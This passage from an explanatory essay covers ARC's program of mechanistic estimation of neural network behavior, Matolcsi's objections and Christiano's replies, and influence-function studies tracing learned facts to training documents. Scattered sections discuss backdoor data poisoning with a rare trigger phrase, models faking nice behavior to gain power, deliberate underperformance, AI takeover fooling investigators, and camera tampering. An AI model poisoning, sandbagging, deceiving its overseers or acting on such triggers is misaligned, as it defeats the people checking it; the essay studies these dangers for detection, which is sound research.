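An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the other tokens, partly because many raw estimates were zero, where the loss is undefined.

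The two versions of importance sampling did best. Quadratic Logit Decomposition came next, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. Adjusting tokens separately worked better in the smaller models, and searching for combinations worked better in the larger ones.

This result doesn't settle which approach is better for real dangers. Importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behavior, which may be impossible. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random makes that output's probability easy to estimate. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoids the search, but it uses only the model's last activations. The experiment also covered only single tokens and inputs made of unrelated words.

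The models in this study had learned from real text, so they had presumably memorized some facts. Each method involved running the model, so these facts could affect the results without an explanation of how the model had memorized them. Even the two methods that fitted distributions were not mechanistic in ARC's sense, since they relied on the assumption that activations on unseen inputs would resemble those in the sample.

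### Sampling the data but not the model

A mechanistic estimate needs an input distribution, and nobody can write one down for a real language model. Winer of ARC proposes learning the distribution from samples. Researchers could use ordinary statistics to describe the inputs, but would have to work out from the weights what the model does with them.

His simplest example has a single input x that follows a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. To estimate the average of a function f from T samples of x, one can run the samples through f and average the results. Or one can use the samples only to estimate the mean of x, then calculate the average of f for a bell curve with that mean. The squared error of both methods shrinks like 1/T, but the second has a smaller constant.

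When the function is ReLU and x has a true mean of 0 and a variance of 1, averaging the outputs has an expected squared error of 0.341/T, the variance of a single output divided by T. The second method computes the average output from the sample mean of x, which has an expected squared error of 1/T. The neuron is active half the time, so the average output changes half as fast as the mean of x. The second method's squared error is therefore about 0.25/T, 27% less than the first method's with the same data.

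The difference is much larger for a rare event. Suppose f is 1 when x exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the true average is 0.00135. With 100 samples, there is an 87% chance that none exceeds 3, which gives an estimate of zero. Estimating the mean first leaves a typical error of about 0.00048, a little over a third of the true average, and its squared error is about 60 times smaller than the first method's. This advantage depends on the assumption that x follows a bell curve. If the real distribution has a different tail, the estimate can be badly wrong however many samples there are.

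Every sample of x helps to estimate the one unknown mean, but one arbitrary fact doesn't help to estimate another. Seeing 500 of a thousand people's birthdays is no help in predicting the other 500. Suppose a network has memorized all thousand. Someone who tests it on the 500 known birthdays will see that it gets them right and correctly guess that it has memorized the rest. A mechanistic estimator can work out the network's other 500 answers from the weights, but if every date is equally likely to be the right one, it will predict that nearly all of those answers are wrong. To avoid this mistake, it needs the information that the network was trained on the same birthdays that the test uses. Similarly, Dugan and colleagues could predict their MLPs' accuracy because they had built them from the table being tested.

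So learning the data from samples puts the facts in the description of the data, and the estimator still has to compare them with the weights. Whether an explanation may take the facts as given is a separate dispute. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on real data, and *Returning to ARC* lists separating "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" among ARC's unmet goals.

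### Data that someone has optimized

Winer treats data and model differently because gradient descent has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimized the parameters of nature this way. This seems right for most facts. Nobody chose athletes' birthdays or the capitals of countries to mislead an estimator, so learning them from a sample carries little danger.

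Data poisoning is an exception. An attacker plants documents in a model's training text, for example to teach it to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The attacker has optimized part of the data and can make the phrase rare on purpose. If it appears in one document in a million, a sample of 100,000 documents has about a 90% chance of missing it. A distribution fitted to that sample may give the phrase almost no probability, in which case even a perfect analysis of the weights will predict that the model is safe on average.

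A mechanistic method could still find the trigger, which has to be in the weights, if the input distribution were broad enough to include the phrase. Hilton suggests something similar for a model that misbehaves only when it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could randomize details such as the president's name instead of writing one convincing document from the future. This would in effect give them a broader distribution than the samples support, and some combination of details might lead the model to make that inference. The estimator would then have to account for what happens when the neurons that detect those details all become active together.

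Poisoning may also teach a model a false fact, if enough documents place the Space Needle in Paris, for example. A sample from the same source will contain the same error, so an estimator could correctly predict a low loss on that source even though the model's answer is false. Text written by other language models creates a related difficulty, because training has optimized the process that produces the text. Winer's rule is therefore safest for data whose origin is known, and sampling alone can't establish the origin.

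## 'Obama' after 'Barack': the dispute over what an explanation may take as given

ARC recently added Winer's rule to its plans. The rule lets researchers sample the data as long as they analyze the model itself. In late 2022, ARC did not treat data separately. It hoped that any behavior of a network has an explanation no larger than the network, and that a program could find this explanation while the network was training.

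ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* uses GPT-3 as an example. If the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in the model, ARC hoped to explain the correlation with an explanation no larger than the model itself, which has 175 billion parameters. People could not read such an explanation, but they wouldn't need to, because another program would use it to check the model.

ARC wanted explanations specific enough to distinguish between different reasons for the same prediction. For example, a model might predict that a smiling face will appear on a security camera because it expects a person to stand there, or because it expects someone to tamper with the camera and show it a picture.

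### Size and search cost

The size of an explanation matters because longer explanations are harder to find. A program that tries bit strings at random needs about 2ᵇ attempts to find a particular string of b bits, so an explanation no longer than the model would take no more attempts to find than the model. Real training improves a model step by step, and ARC hoped that whenever a small change improves the model, an equally small change can update the explanation.

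ARC found a counterexample in the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. ARC estimates that these rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. The rules produce patterns such as the glider, a group of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and a statistical regularity on the grid may make sense only to someone who knows about such a pattern. If the pattern covers 250 cells, a random search for it takes about 2⁵⁰ (roughly a quadrillion) times as many attempts as a random search for the rules. The gap has no upper limit, because patterns can get larger while the rules stay the same. Christiano's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) discusses this case at length.

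ARC therefore replaced the limit on size with a limit on computation. Gliders can affect the statistics of a random grid only if they often appear by chance. A glider with a border of dead cells fills a 5 × 5 square. If each cell is equally likely to be alive or dead, the chance that a given square contains this arrangement is about 1 in 34 million. A grid with billions of cells will contain many gliders, and a program that generates the same number of random cells should find one too. Finding the glider then takes no more computation than running the simulation.

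The general conjecture was that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. ARC knew of no clear counterexample in 2022, but it had no strong argument for the conjecture either.

The pair "Barack" and "Obama" fits within either limit because a model needs few parameters to store it. But neither limit determines whether an explanation may simply state the pair or must give a reason for it.

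### The value of a queen

By 2024, ARC accepted that a model contains empirical regularities, which merely match an average. The average may come from real data, as with "Obama" after "Barack". ARC's research overview that year said the average could also emerge from a system with fully specified rules, like the value of a queen compared with a pawn in chess.

The rules of chess don't assign values to pieces. Players count a queen as about nine pawns because, over many games, it affects the results roughly that much more than a pawn does. Training could tune a chess network's weights to match this value. Playing the games may be close to the quickest way to derive it.

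With enough computing power, someone who knows only the rules of chess could work out what a queen is worth, but no amount would reveal Barack Obama's surname to someone with no data about him. By putting both cases in one category, ARC allowed explanations to take facts about computation as given, as well as facts about the world.

Christiano later described this as scary. If an explanation can include the value of a queen as a brute fact, it's hard to say why it can't also include "the model tells the truth", which is the kind of claim ARC most wants to check.

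### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left after becoming very skeptical of its plans, and then wrote three posts about the obstacles. ARC recommends them to readers who want to understand objections to its research. Matolcsi's biggest worry was empirical regularities. In its hardest discussions, ARC often decided to wait until someone had solved that problem, and Matolcsi came to think it might be the central question and the point where the project was most likely to fail.

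Matolcsi agreed that an explanation of GPT-2 has to take as given that "Obama" follows "Barack" in its training data. But if a model behaves nicely in tests whenever a prompt asks it to, someone could call that a regularity from the training data too, and decline to explain it further. The explanation would then be useless for predicting whether the model will still behave nicely when the tests are over. Matolcsi saw no clear boundary between these two cases.

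ARC planned at the time to measure the quality of an explanation with a numerical score, and to use an automated search to improve the score within a fixed budget of computation. This would avoid drawing a line between what needs explaining and what may be taken as given. Simple regularities such as "Obama" after "Barack" would serve as axioms, and looking for reasons behind them would not raise the score. For a deceptive model, the search would raise the score by breaking "it behaves nicely in tests" into the claims that the model wants power and that pretending to be nice helps it get power. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for constructing such a score or a formal language for the explanations, and doubted that either was possible.

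Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. Its behavior depends on both facts, so the explanation must include both. By most standards, an explanation that derived both from gravity would be better. But if the score rewards such derivations, the search may use up its computation budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned. Such discoveries can be arbitrarily difficult, so the search could run out of computation before it reached anything related to deception.

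Excluding facts about the world and explaining only the model's own reasoning doesn't help much. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could separate the two, and pointed out that people don't understand most of their own psychology. A model's reasoning could likewise have many features whose causes the model hasn't learned. Limiting the explanation to what the model "knows" could avoid this problem, but that is hard to define. ARC was then studying small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and Matolcsi thought it made no sense to ask what such a network understands.

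ARC also considered working backward from catastrophes. A weaker but trusted model would get a lot of time to judge whether each action of a stronger model is catastrophic. Researchers would treat the two models as one large network and ask why it rarely outputs "catastrophic", so they would need to explain only the parts of the stronger model that affect this verdict. Matolcsi agreed that this might make the problem easier in theory, but ARC had no method for tracing the verdict back to those parts.

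### Facts outside the model

A model that runs code relies on a Python interpreter, and one that searches the web relies on what other people have written there. In each case, the model's success rate depends on something that is not in its weights. ARC concluded that an explanation could at best contain as much information about the interpreter or the web as the model has learned.

Matolcsi never understood how this fits with ARC's goal. If a model gets 90% of a set of problems right with the help of a search engine, its success rate depends on what is actually on the web. An explanation that contains only the model's information about the web seems to explain why the model would expect to get 90% right. ARC agreed that it wanted to explain the actual success rate, not the model's expectation.

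People deal with such gaps by relying on others' goals. We don't know where a shop's employees buy its food, but we expect to find food there because they are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. Explanations of what an AI does in the world will probably need steps like this. But if an AI guards a diamond in a vault, "its goal is for the cameras to show a diamond, and it's competent" describes both an honest guard and one that has tampered with the cameras. Matolcsi could not find a rule for how much of an explanation may take this form.

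### Leaving the choice to training

A commenter who defended ARC's plan replied that training already solves a similar problem. A model can't separately memorize that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on for every object, so it has to compress these facts into something more general. It memorizes "Obama" because it can't derive the name from anything. Gradient descent produces this division by lowering the loss, without anyone specifying which facts to compress and which to memorize.

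The commenter hoped for a score that makes the search for explanations run parallel to training. The explanation would then treat "Obama" after "Barack" as an axiom only to the extent that the model does. A deceptive model has reasons for its deception, so the deception isn't an axiom for the model and shouldn't be one in the explanation.

The network that learned addition modulo 113 gives this idea some support. It first stored its training answers and later replaced them with a rule. An explanation that followed its training would have been right to list the answers at first and to derive them from the rule later.

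Matolcsi wasn't convinced. Training favors simple models that fit the data, so it isn't surprising that it divides a model's capacity between facts and rules in a way that helps performance. An explanation used for safety must reliably cover scheming, even where this doesn't help explain the model's performance, without spending effort on countless other things that don't help either. Copying the priorities of training gives no reason to single out scheming. The commenter's argument therefore suits memorized facts better than deception, which is what ARC wants to detect.

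Another suggestion was to avoid real data. One could train a second network to generate inputs from random numbers, and a third to detect catastrophes. How often the model causes a catastrophe on generated inputs would then be a purely mathematical question. Matolcsi replied that this only moves the problem to the generator, which must have learned from real data, so explaining its behavior raises the same questions about facts.

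Hilton of ARC at first defended a more modest goal, a formal framework for explanations that researchers can convincingly apply to neural networks. Matolcsi answered that even this would require dealing with empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic application to alignment can avoid them, if only because any realistic model learns from empirical data. The one exception they found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined set of inputs, which they didn't find compelling. Hilton still thought it easier to develop explanations first, but agreed that ARC should to some extent work on both problems in parallel.

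### Explaining all computation

Christiano, who founded ARC, answered Matolcsi's post in 2026 after returning as executive director. ARC no longer allows explanations to treat things like the value of a queen as brute facts. It now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. An explanation may take facts as given only when they describe data from an unknown input distribution.

Christiano thinks it should be possible to predict from a chess model's weights that losing its queen makes it 96.2% less likely to win against a particular opponent. If the model normally wins half its games, its chance of winning would drop to 1.9%. Measuring that figure to within about 0.1 percentage points would take around 19,000 games. ARC's prediction would have to be more accurate than an estimate made by playing games with the same amount of computation.

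This goal is much more ambitious than ARC's 2024 goal, but it's also easier to tell whether ARC has failed. If ARC can't explain a chess model, it can no longer say that the unexplained part is just an empirical regularity.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano discusses what such an explanation would be good for. Suppose a chess model sometimes decides not to play well. The word "trying" would never appear in the estimator's output, but the predicted chance of winning should fall in exactly those games. Similarly, one could ask how likely it is that an investigation of the model's actions would find something horribly wrong, and the answer should rise sharply when the model starts trying to take over. (This fails if the takeover would fool the investigators too.)

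Someone who already knew the rules of chess could use the explanation to estimate how often the model attempts an illegal move, but the explanation wouldn't teach anyone the rules. Like a list of birthdays, the rules are information that someone has to supply to determine whether an output is correct.

### The estimator and its budget

Christiano writes the new kind of estimator as G_m(X|π). X is the quantity to estimate, such as a model's chance of winning. The explanation, π, which ARC also calls advice, describes the model's structure. The subscript m limits how much computation the estimator may use. An earlier version, G(X|π), had no such limit.

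In the new version, π can be empty if X comes from a random computation, as it is for the wide networks with random weights on which ARC has beaten sampling. If X comes from a trained network, π has to describe the structure that training produced. A trained network also has many details that follow no pattern. These don't go into π, but the estimator captures more of them as m increases.

For a model with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that helps answer typical questions about the model. A question selected for its unusual answer may require extra advice. Suppose the answers to 1,024 questions deviate from the estimates only by chance. The largest deviation will typically be a little over three standard deviations. Someone who asks only that question will find the estimator surprisingly wrong, although it has missed no structure.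 Christiano allows about as many extra bits of advice as it takes to specify the question, and picking one question out of 1,024 takes 10 bits.

The explanation therefore describes the model rather than one of its behaviors. Christiano concludes that ARC no longer needs to decide which behaviors deserve explaining, the problem Matolcsi considered crucial.

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes a "train and explain" version of its conjecture to address how π is found. A training algorithm T turns a random seed into a network's weights. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces π in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the choice of training examples at each step, so E can follow the whole training process. If E takes as long as T, training and explaining the model takes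 twice as much computation as training alone, which ARC would consider a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

This version allows one kind of brute fact back in. Suppose T tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high. Nothing in the weights explains the high average. E has access to how T chose them and can record this in π, which the estimator has to take as given. ARC accepts this because the selection happened during training. So even in a purely computational system, some facts about a network may have no explanation except its history.

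### Advice as compression

ARC doesn't yet know what form the advice should take. Winer of ARC reports that ARC's best guess is some kind of compression, based on Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication, two ideas from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Its sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes the string's structure and leaves out only details that look random.

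Suppose a biased coin comes up heads 900,000 times in a million tosses. A program that outputs the exact sequence typically needs about 469,000 bits. But the only structure in the sequence is the number of heads, which a very short program can specify. The sequence therefore has high Kolmogorov complexity and low sophistication.

Similarly, a list of a thousand arbitrary birthdays takes about 8,500 bits to record, but its structure is just "a thousand dates in no particular order". If the advice only has to contain the structure, it could omit the dates, and the estimator could get them from the weights. Yet Winer also writes that whenever a model learns a new fact, that fact goes into the advice. Winer's examples are a chemical that improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer, and a rule of thumb for choosing moves in Go. A model could use either fact in many situations, so it makes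 sense to include them. It's less clear whether ARC would include a birthday useful for only one question.

AlphaZero shows how far a network can be compressed when there are no such facts to memorize. DeepMind trained it to play board games by having it play against itself, without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could therefore in principle reproduce all its weights, and with them everything it learned about the value of a queen.

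Running that program would mean repeating AlphaZero's entire training, so it would be far too slow to serve as an explanation. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. The shortest would show why the network came out as it did, and the longer ones would let the estimator avoid repeating the training.

A language model has no equally short program, because any program that reproduced its weights from scratch would have to include what the model memorized from its training text. That program would need to be given the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" as input, whereas AlphaZero's program would produce the value of a queen as output. ARC's category of empirical regularities obscured this difference in 2024.

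Winer thinks researchers have to record structure while the model is training, because they may be unable to recover it afterward. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, no analysis of the finished network could find the facts in it, but an observer who had watched the training would already have them.

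Winer describes many of ARC's thoughts on advice as half-baked and says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

### How the new position handles the objections

Christiano's position deals fairly well with the objection that there is no line between brute facts and hidden deception. Whether a model behaves nicely is a result of its computation, so an explanation has to derive it from the weights. Someone could still try to hide the nice behavior in the description of the data, such as "choose a prompt at random, and choose again if the model wouldn't behave nicely on it". But this description contains the whole model, so it's about as complicated as the model itself, while "Obama follows Barack" takes only a tiny fraction of the model's parameters. Penalizing complicated descriptions of the data would therefore rule out the rule for choosing prompts and allow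 the fact about Obama, without anyone having to draw a line between them.

Some data has no description simpler than the data itself. If someone chooses a function f at random and generates pairs of x and f(x), the only way to describe the data is to list the pairs. This agrees with ARC's earlier view that a lookup table is a good enough explanation if nothing better exists. Christiano expects dangerous behavior to have a simpler explanation, because a misaligned model needs machinery for planning, memory and inference, and its behavior is a complicated consequence of that machinery.

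The preference for simplicity is less reliable when models have produced part of the data. A large collection of text by a similar model may be hard to describe without describing the model that wrote it, so the description of the data could include complicated behavior that ARC would rather explain. A related problem arises if an AI hires people or builds another AI to do its work. Christiano grants that nobody could be sure the new AI is aligned, and says ARC's methods are meant to help researchers with that problem, whether they are AIs or humans.

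The problem of allocating effort partly remains. Christiano acknowledges that ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn, and he wants them to be roughly the facts the model has learned. The proposal is to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, because that should include at least everything the model could have learned from the data.

If a model has learned only that apples fall and the Moon orbits, one can predict its loss without deriving either fact from gravity, so there is no benefit to rediscovering Newton's physics. But the method guarantees only that the description includes enough information, and Matolcsi worried that it would include too much. Giving the program that learns about the data roughly the same resources as the model would limit the excess, though the program might still use those resources to learn different facts from the model.

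For facts about the model's own reasoning, the answer depends on cleanly separating structure that training put there, which π describes, from patternless detail, which the estimator works through. Gliders in the Game of Life don't fit neatly into either category, because nobody put them into the rules but they aren't patternless. ARC proposed in 2022 that the estimator might find such structures with its own budget. Similar structures may appear in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. ARC thinks interesting structure can arise by chance much more easily in random recurrent networks than in random MLPs, and in 2025 it was still looking for a way to estimate the average output of random recurrent networks.

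For models that use outside tools, Christiano says the explanation should include facts about the environment, such as "when I type an expression into the calculator, I get an accurate result". Researchers would learn these facts by training something to predict them, then use them to derive the model's success rate from its weights. The explanation would then be about the actual success rate, but it would be only as accurate as the learned facts. If a calculator fails on rare inputs that nobody has observed, the estimate will be too high.

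That also covers the shop employees to some extent, since researchers can learn from experience that the shelves are usually full. But it doesn't provide a rule for the vault, because researchers can also learn from experience that the cameras usually show a diamond, and this is equally true whether the guard is honest or has tampered with the cameras. Christiano agrees that ARC will eventually need a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just the observations.

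### Conjectures behind the plan

ARC's plan to explain all computation depends on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were threes, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Consider a circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a circuit that behaves randomly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none do is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has this property, because it turns the ten final zeros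 into ones.

The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has it for a reason someone can state briefly. More exactly, there is a fast program that reads a circuit and a piece of advice and accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. If the 99% were 100%, every circuit with the property would have a short proof that it has it, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely in general. ARC says it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture is false.

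Matolcsi doubted the principle even in mathematics. The most worrying case was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but Matolcsi and others at ARC could find no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

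ARC regards a trained network's low loss as a surprising property that must have an explanation of this kind. Memorized facts complicate this view. If a network stored a thousand birthdays that matched the ones in a particular text, the match would be an outrageous coincidence, but the reason for it is that the network trained on that text. Gowers' principle is about mathematics, so it applies to the network's loss only after someone has specified the data.

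A second conjecture is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than training the model. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work unnecessary, while Matolcsi puts it at about zero.

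They also disagree about which part is hardest. Christiano expects that if ARC fails, it will probably fail on purely computational problems too, so he thinks it reasonable to leave real data until later. Matolcsi feared that this order of work avoids the most worrying questions, though success on several different algorithmic tasks would have greatly surprised him and given him hope. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, including a model with only 432 parameters and the others in AlgZoo, its collection of small models trained on algorithmic tasks.

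## Explaining an answer by its training documents

When Google DeepMind's team could not find a circuit for recalling athletes' sports, it mentioned that each answer could instead be traced to the training examples behind it. The usual tool for this is the influence function, a method from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. Given a trained network, it estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular answer.

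### The counterfactual and the formula

Suppose someone adds one document to a network's training text and trains the network again. The document's influence on an answer is the resulting change in the logarithm of the answer's probability. Retraining a language model once for every document is out of the question, so influence functions estimate the change from the network as it stands:

influence of z ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

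Here θ stands for the weights, L(z, θ) is the loss on document z, f is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

Reading from the right, the formula starts with the gradient of the loss on z, which gives the direction in which the document pushes the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this push into a change in the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where the other documents constrain the weights. The product with ∇f gives the effect of that change on the answer. With N training documents, adding one copy of z changes the log-probability by about 1/N times this number.

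Suppose a logistic model with a single weight predicts whether "Obama" follows "Barack". If "Obama" follows in 90 of 100 training examples, training sets the probability to 0.9. For one more "Obama" example, the gradient of the loss is −0.1, the curvature is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and ∇f is 0.1. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.09 = 0.111, and dividing by 100 gives a predicted rise of 0.00111 in the natural logarithm of the probability. Retraining on all 101 examples would raise it by 0.00110. An example with a different surname would lower it by about 0.01, nine times as much, because the model gave that outcome a probability of only 0.1.

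When a model learns a fact from many examples, each one seems to contribute almost nothing. If "Obama" was the next word in 999 of 1,000 examples, one more such example would raise its log-probability by only about a millionth.

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights has nearly 3 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store or invert. K-FAC, the approximation that Merullo and colleagues used to sort weights by curvature, treats layers as independent and assumes that the activations entering a layer are independent of the gradients coming back. For a weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC replaces a table of a trillion entries with two tables of a million each. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a refined version that re-estimates the curvature along each direction K-FAC finds.

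The formula also assumes that training reached a unique minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large networks. In practice, researchers add a constant to the curvature. The resulting estimate instead predicts how the finished network would change if someone trained it on the document while penalizing changes to its weights and its other outputs. Grosse and colleagues expect this estimate to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit, which require many weights to change together.

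### Early results on large models

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, counting only influence that passes through the MLP layers. Computing a gradient for every training sequence would have taken as much compute as pretraining, so for most experiments they scanned a subset of at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens.

In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But no single sequence had a large effect. An influence of 1 would multiply an answer's probability by about 2.7, and none of the eight queries plotted for the largest model had a sequence with an influence that high. The paper concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples together.

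The researchers used famous quotations to check whether the method can detect memorization. For all six they tried, the most influential sequences contained the exact passage. The top score was 0.452 for a continuation of the Gettysburg Address but only 0.009 for Tolstoy's line about unhappy families. The Tolstoy completion is much shorter, and the model may also have been nearly certain of it already, as in the example with 999 Obamas.

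The researchers also invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and estimated the influence of different sentences on it. Sentences that gave the office before the name had a strong influence. Those that gave the name first had much less, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so only the name seemed to matter. This is consistent with MEMIT, which needs separate edits for "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and its reverse. The estimates apply near the final weights, though, so full training might still connect the two directions.

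### Facts compared with procedures

If a network memorizes facts but computes sums, the two kinds of answer should depend on different kinds of document. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple math questions, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

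For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains why its factual figure was lower.

The influential documents for mathematics contained methods instead. One was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line. Documents that show how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas a document's influence on one factual question usually didn't predict its influence on another. This is roughly what one would expect if the models used a general rule for slope questions and recalled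 facts individually.

The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, so the models might have relied on rare documents with worked answers that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found documents with answers to reasoning steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, and these documents weren't in the top 500.

Unexpectedly, influence was no more concentrated in a few documents for facts than for mathematics. In the larger model it was slightly less concentrated for facts, although this could be noise. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorize it. That fits *Physics of Language Models*, where models stored more after more exposures.

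### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence it

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. They then searched all of C4, rather than a sample, for the sources of 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the index still took up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also scales each gradient to a fixed magnitude so that long passages don't dominate the results.

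The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. BM25 ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on each passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the ones TrackStar selected had a larger effect than those known to state the fact.

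This result doesn't quite show that passages stating a fact did less to teach the model that fact. The test's extra training step comes at the end of training, when the model may have little left to learn from those passages. TrackStar also ranks passages by their gradients at the same final weights, so the test resembles the method it is used to evaluate.

Influential passages that didn't state the fact can still be informative. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name, much as GPT-2 XL seems to have guessed from the title "Madame". Other passages were probably noise, such as the top result for the city where Cadillac began, which was about a comics podcast.

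Passages stating the fact ranked higher for larger models and for models trained longer. This suggests that better models rely less on such guesses, but the gap remained in the largest model.

### Removing the documents and training again

Only retraining can directly test how a model would answer without particular training documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues did this in *Under the Influence* (2026) with small models based on GPT-2. They trained one on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, that occur together at least ten times in that text. For the facts the model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that contained both names, as well as sentences containing only one if that name was not too common. They then trained a second model on the remaining text.

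Removing the facts' apparent sources from the training data lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The first model had learned about 660 of the facts, and the second, trained without those sources, failed on 261 of these but still answered about 400 correctly. The filter probably missed some sentences that used other names for the same thing. The test was also multiple choice, so a model could benefit from knowing which answers are common. In a few cases removal even helped, as when the model, with fewer sentences about Warsaw, could correctly choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

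The researchers checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences for facts that did depend on them. At best, both names appeared in 26% of the top ten results for the Wikipedia model and 35% for a model trained on other text. The same methods reached 86% on one grammatical pattern. With K-FAC, two thirds of the top results for the Wikipedia model contained only one of the names, including fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

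Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reported that influence functions performed poorly on most tasks they tried. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertain convergence, and the definition of influence functions itself, because a change in a model's weights doesn't always correspond to a change in its behavior.

Retraining needs controls too. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removes facts from Persian training text to test whether a model can answer in Persian using what it learned in English. One version removes sentences that name both the subject and the object of a fact, and another removes every mention of the subject. A control removes a similar amount of unrelated text, since reading less Persian might by itself make a model do worse.

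*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaces the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout pretraining, so the model can't learn, for example, which birthday belongs to which name. Sindlinger and colleagues cite this as evidence that anonymizing names suppresses the learning of facts. The effect is much stronger than the one they got by removing selected sentences.

### Why a network holds a fact and how it returns it

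If we had a list of every document that taught Pythia that Michael Jordan plays basketball, we could explain why the model answers "basketball" and not "baseball", and say what it would have answered if the documents had been different. The list would not explain how five MLP layers get from the name to the sport, because a network with one neuron for Jordan and a network that combines thousands of weak contributions could have learned the fact from the same documents.

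Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, similarly distinguish why a model gave a certain output from why it developed that behavior. They add that the second question has more than one meaning. Documents that come late in training affect a model more, so a document's importance in one actual run can differ from its average importance over many runs that each order the text differently.

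The training documents also don't show which facts a network has learned. Sindlinger and colleagues' model was trained on at least ten sentences pairing the names in each of the 3,221 facts, but it reliably gave the right answer for about a fifth of them. Someone could look up every answer in Wikipedia but couldn't predict the model's loss without knowing which facts it had learned.

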